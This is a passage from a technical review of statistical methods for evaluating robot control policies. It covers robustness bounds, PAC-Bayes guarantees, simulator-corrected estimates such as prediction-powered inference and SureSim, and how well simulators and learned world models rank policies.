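Even a small radius lowers the worst-case success rate substantially, because the drop grows roughly with the square root of the radius. The table also treats 0.80 as exact. If it came from 40 successes in 50 trials, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is 0.68, and the worst case at radius 0.05 around that bound is 0.53.

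The KL divergence of a whole episode is at most the sum of the largest divergences at each step. If the real dynamics differ from the simulator's by a divergence of at most 0.001 per step, a 50-step episode differs by at most 0.05, and a simulated success rate of 0.80 guarantees a real one of at least 0.665. A divergence of 0.001 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.022 per step, for which Lobel and Parr's argument would guarantee only 0.12. The KL condition gives a stronger guarantee because it excludes the worst case for total variation. If the simulated robot never drops the cup but the real one sometimes does, the divergence is infinite.

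### Justifying the radius

For the same reason, a KL ball never includes a situation that the test lacked. Its worst case only reweights situations the evaluator has already seen. If no trial had a second red cup on the table, a ball of any radius would still exclude a canteen full of red cups.

Even for familiar situations, the radius is hard to interpret. The earlier cup-gripping policy had a value of 0.75 when half the cups had handles and 0.66 in the canteen, where one in five did. The KL divergence between the two mixes is 0.19. A ball of that radius around the test episodes guarantees a value of only 0.46, because it also allows changes that make every grip less reliable. If the evaluator knows that only the share of cups with handles can change, they can apply the radius to that share alone. The worst case is then the canteen's mix, and the guarantee rises to 0.66.

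One way to choose a radius is to measure past divergences, such as those between successive months or between hospitals, and take a value above the largest. This assumes that future changes will be no larger than past ones. The measured divergence also includes sampling noise. With ten kinds of situation and 90 records, the divergence between the observed mix and the true one averages about 0.05, even if nothing has changed.

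An evaluator can also start from the required success rate. Suppose a robot with a tested success rate of 0.80 must succeed at least 70% of the time. The guarantee falls to 0.70 at a radius of 0.028, which is the divergence between a mix with 50% handles and one with 38%. People who know the deployment site may be able to judge whether a change of that size is likely, though this doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

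### A cautious estimate from logged data

The radius can instead describe the uncertainty that comes from limited data, in which case the sample size determines it. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to score a policy from a log. Their value is the average reward per step over a very long run. The log can be one unbroken sequence of T steps from an unknown behaviour policy, provided that this policy gives every action some probability. The method assumes a table of states and works as follows:

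1. Count how often each combination of state, action and next state occurs in the log.
2. Consider every combination of an environment and a behaviour policy that could plausibly have produced these counts. For each state, compare the observed mix of actions and next states with the expected mix by relative entropy, then average over the states in the log. Keep the combinations with an average of at most ρ.
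3. Compute the target policy's value in each remaining environment.
4. Report the lowest value.

With ρ = 0 the method returns the value in the fitted model. A larger ρ lowers the reported value, but also lowers the probability that the true value is below it, which Li and colleagues call the out-of-sample disappointment. They prove that this probability shrinks roughly as e^(−ρT), and that no other estimator based on the same counts can achieve this rate while reporting higher values on long logs.

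The trade-off is simplest with one decision and independent trials. If a policy succeeded in 48 of 60 trials, the fitted value is 0.80, and the true success rate is lower than the fitted value about half the time. With ρ = 0.05, the reported value is 0.656, and the probability that the true rate is lower than that is at most e^(−0.05 × 60), or 5%.

For longer tasks the finite-sample guarantee is much weaker. The logarithm of the disappointment probability is at most

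−ρT + ln T + (SA)² × ln(T + 1) + c,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With five states, two actions and 10,000 steps, the two middle terms add up to 930. Guaranteeing a 5% risk therefore takes a radius of at least 0.093, about 300 times the 0.0003 that the simple rate suggests. The constant c depends on the unknown environment, so an evaluator cannot compute the exact guarantee. Finding the worst environment is also hard. The running time of the proposed method grows exponentially with the number of states and actions, although Li and colleagues report that it works well on standard test problems.

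This guarantee assumes that the dynamics in deployment are the same as those in the log, so an evaluator who expects them to change needs to allow for that separately.

### From a sample of environments to new ones

Evaluators often want to know how a policy will perform across many environments, not just one. For example, a drone may be trained in a sample of N rooms, usually simulated, and then have to fly through rooms that nobody has mapped. A policy that does well in the N training rooms may have adapted to their particular layouts.

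Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, treat each environment as one data point, as a supervised-learning algorithm treats one labelled image. They use PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average performance of a random mixture of policies. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The engineer chooses a prior, a distribution over policies, before seeing the sampled environments. Training then produces another distribution, the posterior, and the drone draws its policy from it. For costs between 0 and 1, a standard form of the bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ

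expected cost in new environments ≤ average cost in the N environments + √{ [KL(posterior ‖ prior) + ln(2√N / δ)] / (2N) }.

The bound holds for all posteriors at once, so the engineer can use the same environments to search for the best posterior and to certify it. The KL term penalizes this search because it grows as training moves the posterior away from the prior.

Suppose the engineer has 50 candidate policies, gives them equal prior probability and picks one that crashes in 10% of 100 sampled rooms. The KL term is ln 50, or 3.9, and the margin is 22 percentage points, so with 95% confidence the policy crashes in at most 32% of new rooms. If the engineer instead draws at random from the ten best policies, which crash in 12% of the rooms on average, the KL term falls to ln 5 and the bound is 31%. If the single policy crashed in 10% of 1,000 sampled rooms, its bound would be 17%.

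For neural networks, the prior and posterior can be normal distributions over the network's weights. If training shifts the mean of each of 1,000 weights by a tenth of its standard deviation, the KL term is 5, about the same as for choosing one policy out of 150. Majumdar and colleagues train such networks by minimising the bound rather than the training cost. They applied this to simulated obstacle avoidance and grasping, and to the Parrot Swing, a small drone that flew through different arrangements of obstacles.

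Testing on held-out environments is simpler and often competitive. An engineer who trains on 50 of the 100 rooms and tests the chosen policy in the other 50 gets a one-sided 95% margin of 0.17, which is smaller than the 0.22 above. The PAC-Bayes bound is more useful when environments are hard to obtain and the policy needs all of them for training.

Both methods require the sampled rooms to be independent draws from the distribution the drone will meet. A thousand simulated rooms with the wrong air resistance give a tight bound on performance in the simulator, but the engineer has to add the simulator's error to get a bound for real flight.

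## Correcting simulated scores with a few real trials

The bounds in the last section are loose because they allow for a simulator whose errors all push the score in the same direction. An evaluator who can run some real trials can use them to estimate how far off the simulated score is on average, then correct a score based on thousands of simulated episodes without assuming this worst case.

### Adding the average difference

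The evaluator draws n situations from the deployment environment, such as a particular cup in a particular position. The policy runs in each of them on the real robot and again in a simulated copy. The evaluator then draws N more situations, usually many more, and runs the policy in those only in simulation. If Y is the real return and F the simulated score, the estimate is

Ĵ = (average of F over the N simulated situations) + (average of Y − F over the n paired trials).

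Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published this method, called prediction-powered inference, in *Science* in 2023. It suits problems where accurate measurements are hard to get but predictions are easy to make. In astronomy, for example, people label a few galaxy images by hand and a computer-vision model labels the rest.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is, because on average it equals

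E[F] + (E[Y] − E[F]) = E[Y] = J(π, M*).

Suppose the policy for the cup task succeeds in 81% of 10,000 simulated situations. In 50 paired trials, the real and simulated attempts both succeed 29 times, only the simulated one succeeds 11 times, only the real one succeeds once, and both fail 9 times. The simulated attempts succeed 40 times and the real ones 30 times, so the average difference is −0.20 and the corrected estimate is 0.61. Its standard error is 0.063, compared with 0.069 for the 50 real trials alone. Adding the simulations reduces the standard error about as much as running ten more real trials would.

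A bad simulator can make the corrected estimate less precise, but it does not bias it. If the simulator scored every trial as a success, the estimate would be 1.00 − 0.40 = 0.60, exactly the real average. If it scored each trial by coin toss, the estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would rise to 0.10.

The correction also removes the winner's curse. A policy trained in the simulator may score too high there, but the excess also appears in the paired situations, so subtracting the gap between their simulated and real scores cancels it. This works only if the real trials played no part in choosing the policy or adjusting the simulator.

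The paired trials and the additional simulations must draw their situations from the same distribution. Suppose the simulator of the cup-gripping policy is perfect, but the evaluator runs the paired trials in the canteen, where one cup in five has a handle, and runs the additional simulations with handles on half the cups. The real and simulated results agree on the pairs, averaging 0.66, so the correction is zero. The estimate is then 0.75, although the policy averages 0.66 in the canteen.

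### How much correlation it takes

The variance of the estimate is

Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n.

More simulation shrinks only the left-hand term. With unlimited simulation, the corrected estimate is more precise than the real average only if Var(Y − F) is smaller than Var(Y). Let σ_Y and σ_F be the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores and ρ the correlation between them on paired trials. Then

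Var(Y − F) = σ_Y² + σ_F² − 2ρσ_Yσ_F.

If the two standard deviations are equal, this is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is below σ² only when ρ exceeds 0.5. In general, ρ must exceed σ_F/(2σ_Y). In the cup example, the simulated outcomes vary a little less than the real ones, so the threshold is 0.41, and the correlation of 0.51 exceeds it.

The evaluator can do better by giving the simulator a weight λ:

Ĵ_λ = (average of Y) + λ × (average of F over the N situations − average of F over the pairs).

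Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, and λ = 0 gives the average of the real trials. The result is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, because the two averages of F have the same expected value. With unlimited simulation, the variance is lowest at λ = ρσ_Y/σ_F, where it equals (1 − ρ²)σ_Y²/n. The table shows what 60 paired trials are then worth, assuming σ_Y = σ_F.

| Correlation | Real trials they are worth, λ = 1 | Real trials they are worth, best λ |
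|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 118 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 316 |

With n real trials and N extra simulated situations, the best weight on the simulated scores reduces the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² × N/(n + N) of its value with real trials alone, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real scores. If ρ is 0.7, this fraction is 0.76 with one extra simulated situation per real trial, 0.55 with ten and 0.51 with an unlimited number.

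### Why a perfect simulator may not help

How much the correction helps depends on the correlation between simulated and real outcomes in single trials. Simulator studies often report the correlation between average success rates instead, which can be much higher. *SceneRig* (2026) describes a system that builds a simulated scene from one camera image. Across ten combinations of policy and task, its simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.92, but the simulated outcome matched the real one in only 69% of episodes. If both success rates were near one half, 69% agreement would mean a single-trial correlation of 0.38, and the correction with λ = 1 would make the estimate less precise.

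Chance within a situation limits the correlation even when the simulator has no errors. Suppose a simulator has exactly the right success rates for the cup-gripping policy, 0.9 on cups with handles and 0.6 on the others, and half the cups have handles. The variance of a real outcome is 0.1875, of which only 0.0225 comes from the type of cup. The rest is chance, which is independent between simulated and real attempts. If the evaluator simulates each paired situation once, the correlation is 0.12 and the variance of the difference is 0.33, much higher than the 0.1875 from real trials alone. If the evaluator averages many simulated attempts per situation, the correlation rises to 0.35 and the variance falls to 0.165, 12% lower than with real trials alone. A simulator could improve on this only by also predicting the chance variation in the real outcomes.

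### SureSim on a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues turned prediction-powered inference into a procedure for robots, called SureSim:

1. Draw n + N situations from the deployment distribution and build a simulated copy of each.
2. Run the policy in all the copies.
3. Pick n of the situations at random and run the policy there on the real robot.
4. Give each situation a value. For a situation without a real trial, the value is the simulated score F. For one with a real trial, it is F + (Y − F) × (n + N)/n.
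5. Compute a betting interval for the average of these n + N values.

The average in step 5 is essentially the corrected estimate, except that the paired simulations also count towards the simulated average. Hoeffding's interval is a poor choice here because the differences Y − F can range from −1 to 1. With 50 pairs, its half-width for the average difference would be 0.38, twice the half-width for 50 real trials, however good the simulator was.

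The experiments used a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. The researchers had about 120 real objects, made a 3D model of each from a single photograph, and took up to 2,100 more objects from an existing library of 3D models. They gave partial credit, for example 0.5 for a grasp without a correct placement. To raise the correlation between simulated and real scores, they used the same random seed on the robot and in the simulator, and averaged 20 simulated attempts from starting positions within a 2 cm square around the real starting position.

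One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot policy, after further training on seven objects. The table gives the results with 60 paired trials and 90% intervals.

| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, many objects | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
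| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato policy, adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so reaching 0.16 with real trials alone would take about 82 objects, which agrees with the reported saving. Based on the variances alone, the width would be about 0.14. The actual interval is probably wider because of the finite-sample guarantee, since the values in step 4 can range from about −13 to 14. Each trial in this experiment is one object, and its real score is the average of five attempts, so the 60 paired trials took 300 robot runs.

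With the three easier positions, π0 scored 0.98 on average, so there were hardly any failures to predict, and subtracting the simulated scores only added noise. For such cases, Badithela and colleagues offer a hedged version that assigns a quarter of the permitted error to an interval from the real trials alone and the rest to SureSim, then combines the two.

Adding simulations soon stopped narrowing the interval. For π0 with four starting positions, the interval had nearly reached its minimum width after 500 additional simulations. When the researchers sampled the library repeatedly to get 50,000 simulations, the width stopped falling within the first 5,000.

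The weak point is that the guarantee holds only if the real objects and the library objects come from the same distribution, as Badithela and colleagues acknowledge. With four starting positions, π0 scored 0.825 on the real objects, 0.820 on their simulated copies and 0.772 on the library objects, so the corrected estimate is about 0.78. If both sets are samples of the same kitchen items, the real objects happened to be easy, and 0.78 is a better estimate than 0.825. If the library objects are harder than those the robot will meet, the correction adds a bias that the interval doesn't account for. Badithela and colleagues also acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

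### Tuned weights and intervals that miss

SureSim uses λ = 1, while *Sim2Val* (2025), which comes from work on self-driving cars, tunes the weight. Statisticians call a simulated score used this way a control variate. The method can also replace the raw simulated score with a learned prediction of the real result, based on that score and features of the situation. The paper reports that this can greatly increase the correlation with real results.

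Training the predictor on paired trials leaves fewer for the estimate. Suppose an evaluator has 60 pairs with a correlation of 0.5 and trains on 20 of them. The remaining 40 give a more precise estimate than the original 60 only if training raises the correlation above 0.71. Where possible, *Sim2Val* trains on data from outside the paired set instead.

Badithela and colleagues object that the intervals can be too narrow. The evaluator estimates the best weight and the variance from the same few pairs, then puts the variance into Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often an estimate strays far from its average. The inequality requires the true variance or a larger value, and an estimate from a small sample can easily be too low. In tests on artificial data with 100 pairs and a correlation of 0.97, the intervals missed the true value too often as the amount of simulation grew. With one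 exception, at 99% confidence, they were narrower than SureSim's only in settings where they also missed too often. An evaluator with real data cannot tell whether the intervals are missing too often.

Chebyshev's inequality also gives wide intervals at high confidence. They extend 4.5 standard errors either side of the estimate at 95% and 100 at 99.99%, compared with 2.0 and 3.9 for the normal approximation. But unlike the betting interval, Chebyshev's inequality does not require scores with known limits.

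An evaluator can keep most of the benefit of tuning λ by estimating it on a pilot set of pairs and fixing it before collecting the rest. The values Y − λF from the new pairs then lie between −λ and 1, and the finite-sample guarantee applies to them as before.

### Predicting from the situation instead of replaying it

Building a simulated copy of every real trial is often impossible, for instance when the simulations and the real tests come from different robots. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) instead train a neural network to predict the real result from a description of the situation, using whatever related data exist, such as simulations, results from older versions of the policy, or tests in another city. They then average the predictions over many situations from the deployment environment and add the average error on real trials that the network did not see in training.

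The estimate is unbiased by the same proof as before, with the prediction in place of F. The related data may come from anywhere, but the situations in the average must come from the deployment environment. A driving company can get these situations from recordings of ordinary journeys, without testing the new policy on the road.

In tests on self-driving and robot manipulation, the method reduced the variance by up to 38.4%, as much as running about 62% more real trials would. The gain can be much smaller, as in the cup example, where even predicting the correct success rate for each type of cup removes only 12% of the variance. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, note that the method needs a prediction for every real trial and that its intervals are guaranteed only in the limit of large samples.

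### Using simulators to choose the bets

Chen and Weng use simulators in a different way, which requires no pairs at all. The gambler behind a betting interval wins fastest by knowing the true mean and variance of the returns. The ordinary method estimates them from earlier trials, which is hard when there have been only five. Chen and Weng take them from a bank of simulators:

1. Compute the mean and variance of the policy's score in each simulator, and give every simulator the same trust.
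2. Before each real trial, average the means and the variances, weighted by trust, to get m and v.
3. For every candidate value μ, set the stake to (m − μ) / [v + (m − μ)²], or a fixed fraction of it, within limits that keep the wealth positive.
4. Run the trial, observe the return r, and update the gambler's wealth for each μ in the usual way, by a factor of 1 + stake × (r − μ).
5. Raise the trust in simulators under which r was a likely result and lower it for the others. Go back to step 2.

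Suppose one simulator predicts a success rate of 0.8, another predicts 0.5, and each starts with 50% of the trust. Their variances are 0.16 and 0.25, so m is 0.65 and v is 0.205. The stake against a candidate success rate of 0.9 is −0.93. Wealth rises to 1.84 if the real trial fails and falls to 0.91 if it succeeds. At the standard learning rate of 1, a failure also reduces trust in the 0.8 simulator to 22%.

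If the true success rate is 0.9, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.907 + 0.1 × 1.84 = 1, whatever the simulators predicted. The interval is therefore valid with any bank and at any stopping point if the real trials are independent and the scores have known limits, although bad simulators make it wider.

Here the simulators only improve the stakes and provide no evidence about the policy's value, which limits how many real trials they can save. If the true success rate is 0.7, even a gambler who knows this needs about 36 trials on average to rule out 0.5. Prediction-powered inference has no such limit, because a highly correlated simulator reduces the variance. The betting method's advantage should therefore be greatest with few trials, before the ordinary method has estimated the mean and variance from the data.

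Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial data and three robots. A humanoid followed joystick commands, a wheeled robot arm had to find small targets while moving, and a four-legged robot had to recover after being hit by a swinging steel ball. For the arm and the four-legged robot, they used existing test results and had no matching simulators, so the bank consisted of up to several hundred made-up score distributions, which amount to reasonable guesses about the mean and variance.

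The betting method's intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods, and 32% narrower with at most 30 trials. These averages exclude SureSim, which needs paired simulations and so could be applied only to the humanoid task, where the betting method's intervals were narrower. A deliberately biased bank still narrowed the intervals by 23% on average, but with a spread of ± 60%, so it must sometimes have widened them.

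*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, by Chen, Mahboob and Weng, describes an earlier version that gives a single estimate without an interval. It averages the real results, weighting each by the size of the bet placed on it. The bet shrinks to zero as the running estimate approaches the simulators' prediction, so the estimate tends to settle there. This helps when the prediction is good and biases the estimate when it is poor. In a test on a robot arm that moved a small bucket, most banks of simulators gave a more accurate estimate of the placement error than the plain average, but a biased bank did not.

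### Correcting synthetic episodes with a log

When nobody can try the new policy, an evaluator can take the correction from logged episodes. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, combine prediction-powered inference with importance weights in a method called DR-PPI:

1. Split the log in half and fit a model that generates episodes to one half.
2. Run the target policy in this model many times and average the returns.
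3. For each episode in the other half, multiply the recorded return by its importance weight. Subtract the average return of several generated episodes in which the target policy starts from the same state.
4. Add the average of these differences to the result of step 2.
5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two estimates.

The weighted returns have the right average, and the model's errors cancel as before. The interval uses the normal approximation, so it is valid only in the limit of large samples. The table gives the width of the 95% intervals in four tests, with an asterisk on those that missed the true value.

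| Test | Importance sampling alone | DR-PPI | Logged and generated episodes pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | 1,930 | 1,918 | 55* |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 1.58 | 1.19 | 0.008* |
| Simulated running robot | 281.9 | 281.8 | 152* |
| Potassium doses in hospital records | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0.008* |

Treating generated episodes as real gave very narrow intervals around the wrong value. DR-PPI avoided that error, and over repeated runs its intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time. But they were clearly narrower than importance sampling's intervals only in the sepsis simulation. This is because the weight still multiplies the whole return, whereas in the doubly robust estimator it multiplies only the prediction error. Mandyam and colleagues found that DR-PPI helps most when the environment is random and the generating model is good.

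They also cap the largest weights, which introduces a bias that the theorem does not cover. Wrong behaviour probabilities can also reduce coverage. In the inventory test, the logged policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 0.091, and errors of 0.02 in most of those probabilities reduced coverage from 96% to 82%.

Another method in the paper, CP-Gen, gives an interval for the policy's value from one starting state, such as a particular stage of a disease. It applies conformal prediction to the differences between logged and generated returns. The theorem guarantees coverage of the difference for one new pair of episodes, up to an error term, but the policy's value depends on the average difference, which usually lies inside the interval but can fall outside it. If 2% of real episodes score 100 points below the model's and the rest match exactly, a 95% interval for one difference can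 contain only zero, although the average difference is −2.

Pairing whole episodes becomes harder as they get longer, because a small early difference can make the real and simulated runs diverge. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) pairs single steps instead. The method resets the simulator to each logged state, repeats the logged action and corrects the value function's error for the difference between the simulated and the real next state. The simulator must allow this, and the evaluator needs an estimate of how much more often the policy visits each state and action in reality than in simulation.

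### Deciding whether to simulate more

An evaluator with a simulator and a limited number of real trials can proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the policy and the simulator. Write down the distribution of situations, and draw both the paired and the simulation-only situations from it.
2. Run a pilot of 20 to 50 paired trials, with the same random seed on both sides where possible and several simulated attempts per situation.
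3. Compute the variance of the real scores, the variance of the differences and the correlation.
4. Work out how many real trials the simulations would replace, and compare the cost of those trials with the cost of building the simulated copies.
5. If simulation is worth the cost, fix λ from the pilot, simulate about ten situations for each planned real trial, and compute a finite-sample interval from new pairs.

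At a correlation of 0.6 and the best λ, 60 pairs of real and simulated trials are worth at most 94 real trials, so the simulations should cost less than the 34 extra real trials they replace. It is safer to expect a smaller gain, because SureSim saved about a quarter of the trials at a correlation of 0.72, where the variances alone suggest a saving of nearly half.

The pilot estimates the correlation only roughly. With 20 pairs, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.8, and with 50 pairs the interval is still about 0.4 to 0.75. If the result is close to the threshold, the hedged version of SureSim is safer than a firm decision either way.

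Mandyam and colleagues suggest computing the interval with and without the synthetic data and reporting the narrower one. Because that choice depends on the results, the risk of missing the true value can rise from 5% to as much as 10%. Computing both intervals at 97.5% confidence keeps the risk to at most 5%.

If the pilot shows a correlation near zero, the evaluator should spend the remaining budget on real trials. A low correlation may have a cause worth fixing, such as a single simulated attempt per situation or a camera in the wrong place. After changing the simulator, the evaluator needs new pairs to remeasure the correlation.

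## How well simulators and learned world models rank policies

A simulator that is too inaccurate to estimate a policy's value may still show which policies are worth testing in the real environment. If an engineer has trained eight policies and has time for 150 real trials, testing all eight allows about 19 trials each, while testing only the simulator's top three allows 50 each. This works even if the simulated scores are all far too low, as long as the best policy is among the top three.

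### Measuring agreement

Researchers check a simulator by running several policies both in it and on the real robot, then comparing the success rates. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of rates follow a straight line. If x is a policy's real success rate, y its simulated rate, and x̄ and ȳ the averages over the policies, then

r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ (x − x̄)² × Σ (y − ȳ)² ].

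Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their rates. Kendall correlation is the share of policy pairs that the simulator puts in the right order, minus the share it puts in the wrong order. All three equal 1 for perfect agreement.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Each policy's maximum rank violation is the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator orders wrongly relative to it. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all the policies, so 0 is best.

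Here are four invented policies and three invented simulators.

| | Real | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Policy B | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Policy C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Policy D | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Pearson | | 0.996 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Spearman | | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Kendall | | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
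| MMRV | | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Average absolute error | | 0.275 | 0.04 | 0.125 |
| Loss from deploying the top-scored policy | | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

Simulator 1 greatly underestimates every policy but ranks them all correctly. Simulator 2 has the most accurate scores, but it ranks B above A, so an engineer who relies on it would choose B and lose 10 percentage points. Simulator 3 also gets one pair wrong and has the same rank correlations as Simulator 2. Its MMRV is three times as large because C and D, the policies it misorders, are further apart than A and B, but this mistake doesn't affect the choice of an engineer who only wants the best policy.

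Li and colleagues point out that Pearson correlation also depends on the range of policies tested. Simulator 2's correlation is 0.97 across all four policies, 0.88 without D, and −1 with only A and B, although its scores for the individual policies are the same in each case.

### Evidence from robots

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for two common types of robot arm. Their stated goal was to get the relative performance of policies right, not to reproduce their real success rates. They tuned the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until recorded commands moved it along the same path as the real arm, and they put real photographs behind the simulated objects, without trying to copy the real scenes exactly. The 2025 conference version reports a strong correlation between simulated and real success rates across more than 1,500 paired evaluations in eight families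 of tasks.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team used a video generator instead of a physics engine in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team fine-tuned the video model Veo on robot recordings. The model takes the images from the robot's four cameras and the arm positions that the policy outputs, and generates the next images. The policy then acts on these images. People watched each eight-second video and judged whether the robot had completed the task.

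The team compared eight versions of one policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their real success rates. *Physical AI* attributes the underestimate to errors in contact and motion.

The team then tested five of the versions in altered scenes. An image editor added a coloured cloth, a toy or an unfamiliar object to the first frame, and the researchers built the same scene on a real table. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would affect performance least and a new object to handle would affect it most, with a new background in between. The Pearson correlation across these conditions was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. All five versions did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made them harder to tell apart. The study used more than 1,600 real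 trials.

*RoboWorld* reports the highest correlation of the three. Its learned simulator ran eight policies from the starting images of the RoboArena benchmark and produced 4,186 videos of 30 seconds each. The Pearson correlation with the real leaderboard was 0.989 and the Spearman correlation was 0.970, equivalent to roughly one swap between neighbouring policies in the ranking. The correlation improved with the number of trials. GPT-4o, a language model that can interpret images, scored each video from 0 to 5 for progress, so a policy that picks up the right object gets credit even if the object then vanishes because of a fault in the video. This makes the ranking more robust, but the scores don't estimate the success rate.

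A similar result in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) is less useful for choosing between untested policies. Across six RoboArena policies and 90 matched sessions, simulated success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 with real ones and an MMRV of 0.002. But the simulator replayed the actions each policy had taken in the real session. Those actions already reflect what the real scene looked like after every step, and recording them requires running the policy on the robot.

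Learned simulators can also be too optimistic. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, fine-tuned a video model on recordings of a surgical robot and used it to test three policies, each at two stages of training, on four suturing tasks. Simulated success rates were 14 percentage points too high on average. Training the model without recordings of failures raised the excess to 32.5 points but raised the MMRV only from 0.129 to 0.146. Each policy had only ten real trials per task, which gives a standard error of up to 0.16, so some of the apparent ranking errors probably come from chance variation in the real trials.

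Overestimating every policy by the same amount does not affect their ranking, but the overestimate may vary between policies. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two world models overestimated weak policies the most, which narrowed the gaps between weak and strong ones. Random error can more easily reverse the order of policies when the gaps between them are smaller.

### Close contenders

When policies differ greatly in quality, a simulator can get a high correlation just by separating the good ones from the bad ones. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested world models on eight policies whose success rates, measured in a physics simulator rather than real trials, ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. One world model had a Pearson correlation of 0.91, but it underestimated the three strongest policies. It predicted about 67%, 69% and 67% for policies with reference rates of 79%, 82% and 85%, ranking the best of the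 three last by a fraction of a point. The study's own world model ranked all eight correctly and was off by 2.8 points on average.

Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculated how much an engineer could lose by trusting a simulator with a given correlation. For K policies with success rates between 0 and 1, the loss from deploying the policy with the highest simulated score is at most

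√[ K × (1 − r²) / 2 ].

For six policies and r = 0.983, the limit is 0.32, because correlation depends on squared errors. If the top two policies are 0.10 apart, a simulator can reverse them by underrating the better one and overrating the other by just over 0.05 each. These errors hardly affect the correlation if the other policies' scores are far from those two.

The limit grows with the number of policies. With fifteen or more, a correlation of r = 0.9 cannot rule out any loss, however large. Viola also examined 51 correlations published in eleven papers on robot evaluation. None was high enough to guarantee choosing a policy within 5 points of the best on each task. The highest, 0.995, still allowed a loss of 14.4 points.

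The MMRV gives a much tighter limit of K times its value, or half that if no two policies tie for the top simulated score. For the six RoboArena policies, an MMRV of 0.002 limits the loss in measured success rate to 0.012. With 90 sessions per policy, each measured rate has a standard error of about 0.05, so the policy that did best in the sessions may not have the highest true success rate.

These limits describe the worst possible simulator with the reported statistic, and ordinary random errors cause much smaller losses. When Viola added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.08 to published success rates, the limit calculated from the correlation was 31 times the average loss.

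A perfect MMRV can also mislead if researchers compute it separately for each task but an engineer deploys one policy for all of them. Suppose policy A really succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 40% on another, and policy B succeeds 50% of the time on both. A simulator gives A 52% and B 50% on the first task, and A 10% and B 60% on the second. It ranks the policies correctly on each task, so the MMRV is 0 on both. But B has the higher average in simulation (55% against A's 31%), although A has the higher average in reality (65% against B's 50%).

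### Conditions that change the ranking

A ranking also depends on the test setup. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, changed one condition at a time in simulation without changing the models. X-VLA and π0.5 both succeeded about 98% of the time from a benchmark's standard starting positions. The researchers then moved the target object by 4 to 12 cm, keeping only positions from which a third model usually succeeded. X-VLA's success rate fell to 22.1% and π0.5's to 89.5%.

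The wording of instructions also changed the ranking. Most instructions in one robustness benchmark accidentally include technical parameters. On one set of tasks, π0 led a smaller model by 36.5 points with that text but trailed it by 12.4 points without it.

In a separate test, Ide and colleagues compared simulated rankings of five policies with published real-robot results, using 3,876 episodes in SIMPLER's environments. The Kendall correlation was 0.60, which means that eight of the ten pairs of policies were in the right order if there were no ties. A random ordering would do at least that well 12% of the time. Moving the objects gave the same correlation and an MMRV of 0.056 instead of 0.064, a difference well within the noise. Harder starting positions revealed large differences between models in simulation, but this test does not show that they predict real rankings any better.

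*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) studied what makes simulators agree with reality. It tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, in three simulators and on a real robot, using 11,800 simulated episodes and 1,115 real ones. The tests varied the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to handle. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the simulated and real policy rankings for each kind of change.

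| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Not available | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.030 |

SIMPLER did much worse here than its original validation suggested, but the policies were newer and the researchers had to build some of the tasks themselves. The real-world rankings are also uncertain, because each policy had only about 45 real episodes for each kind of change (five per task), and the standard error of its success rate was up to 0.07.

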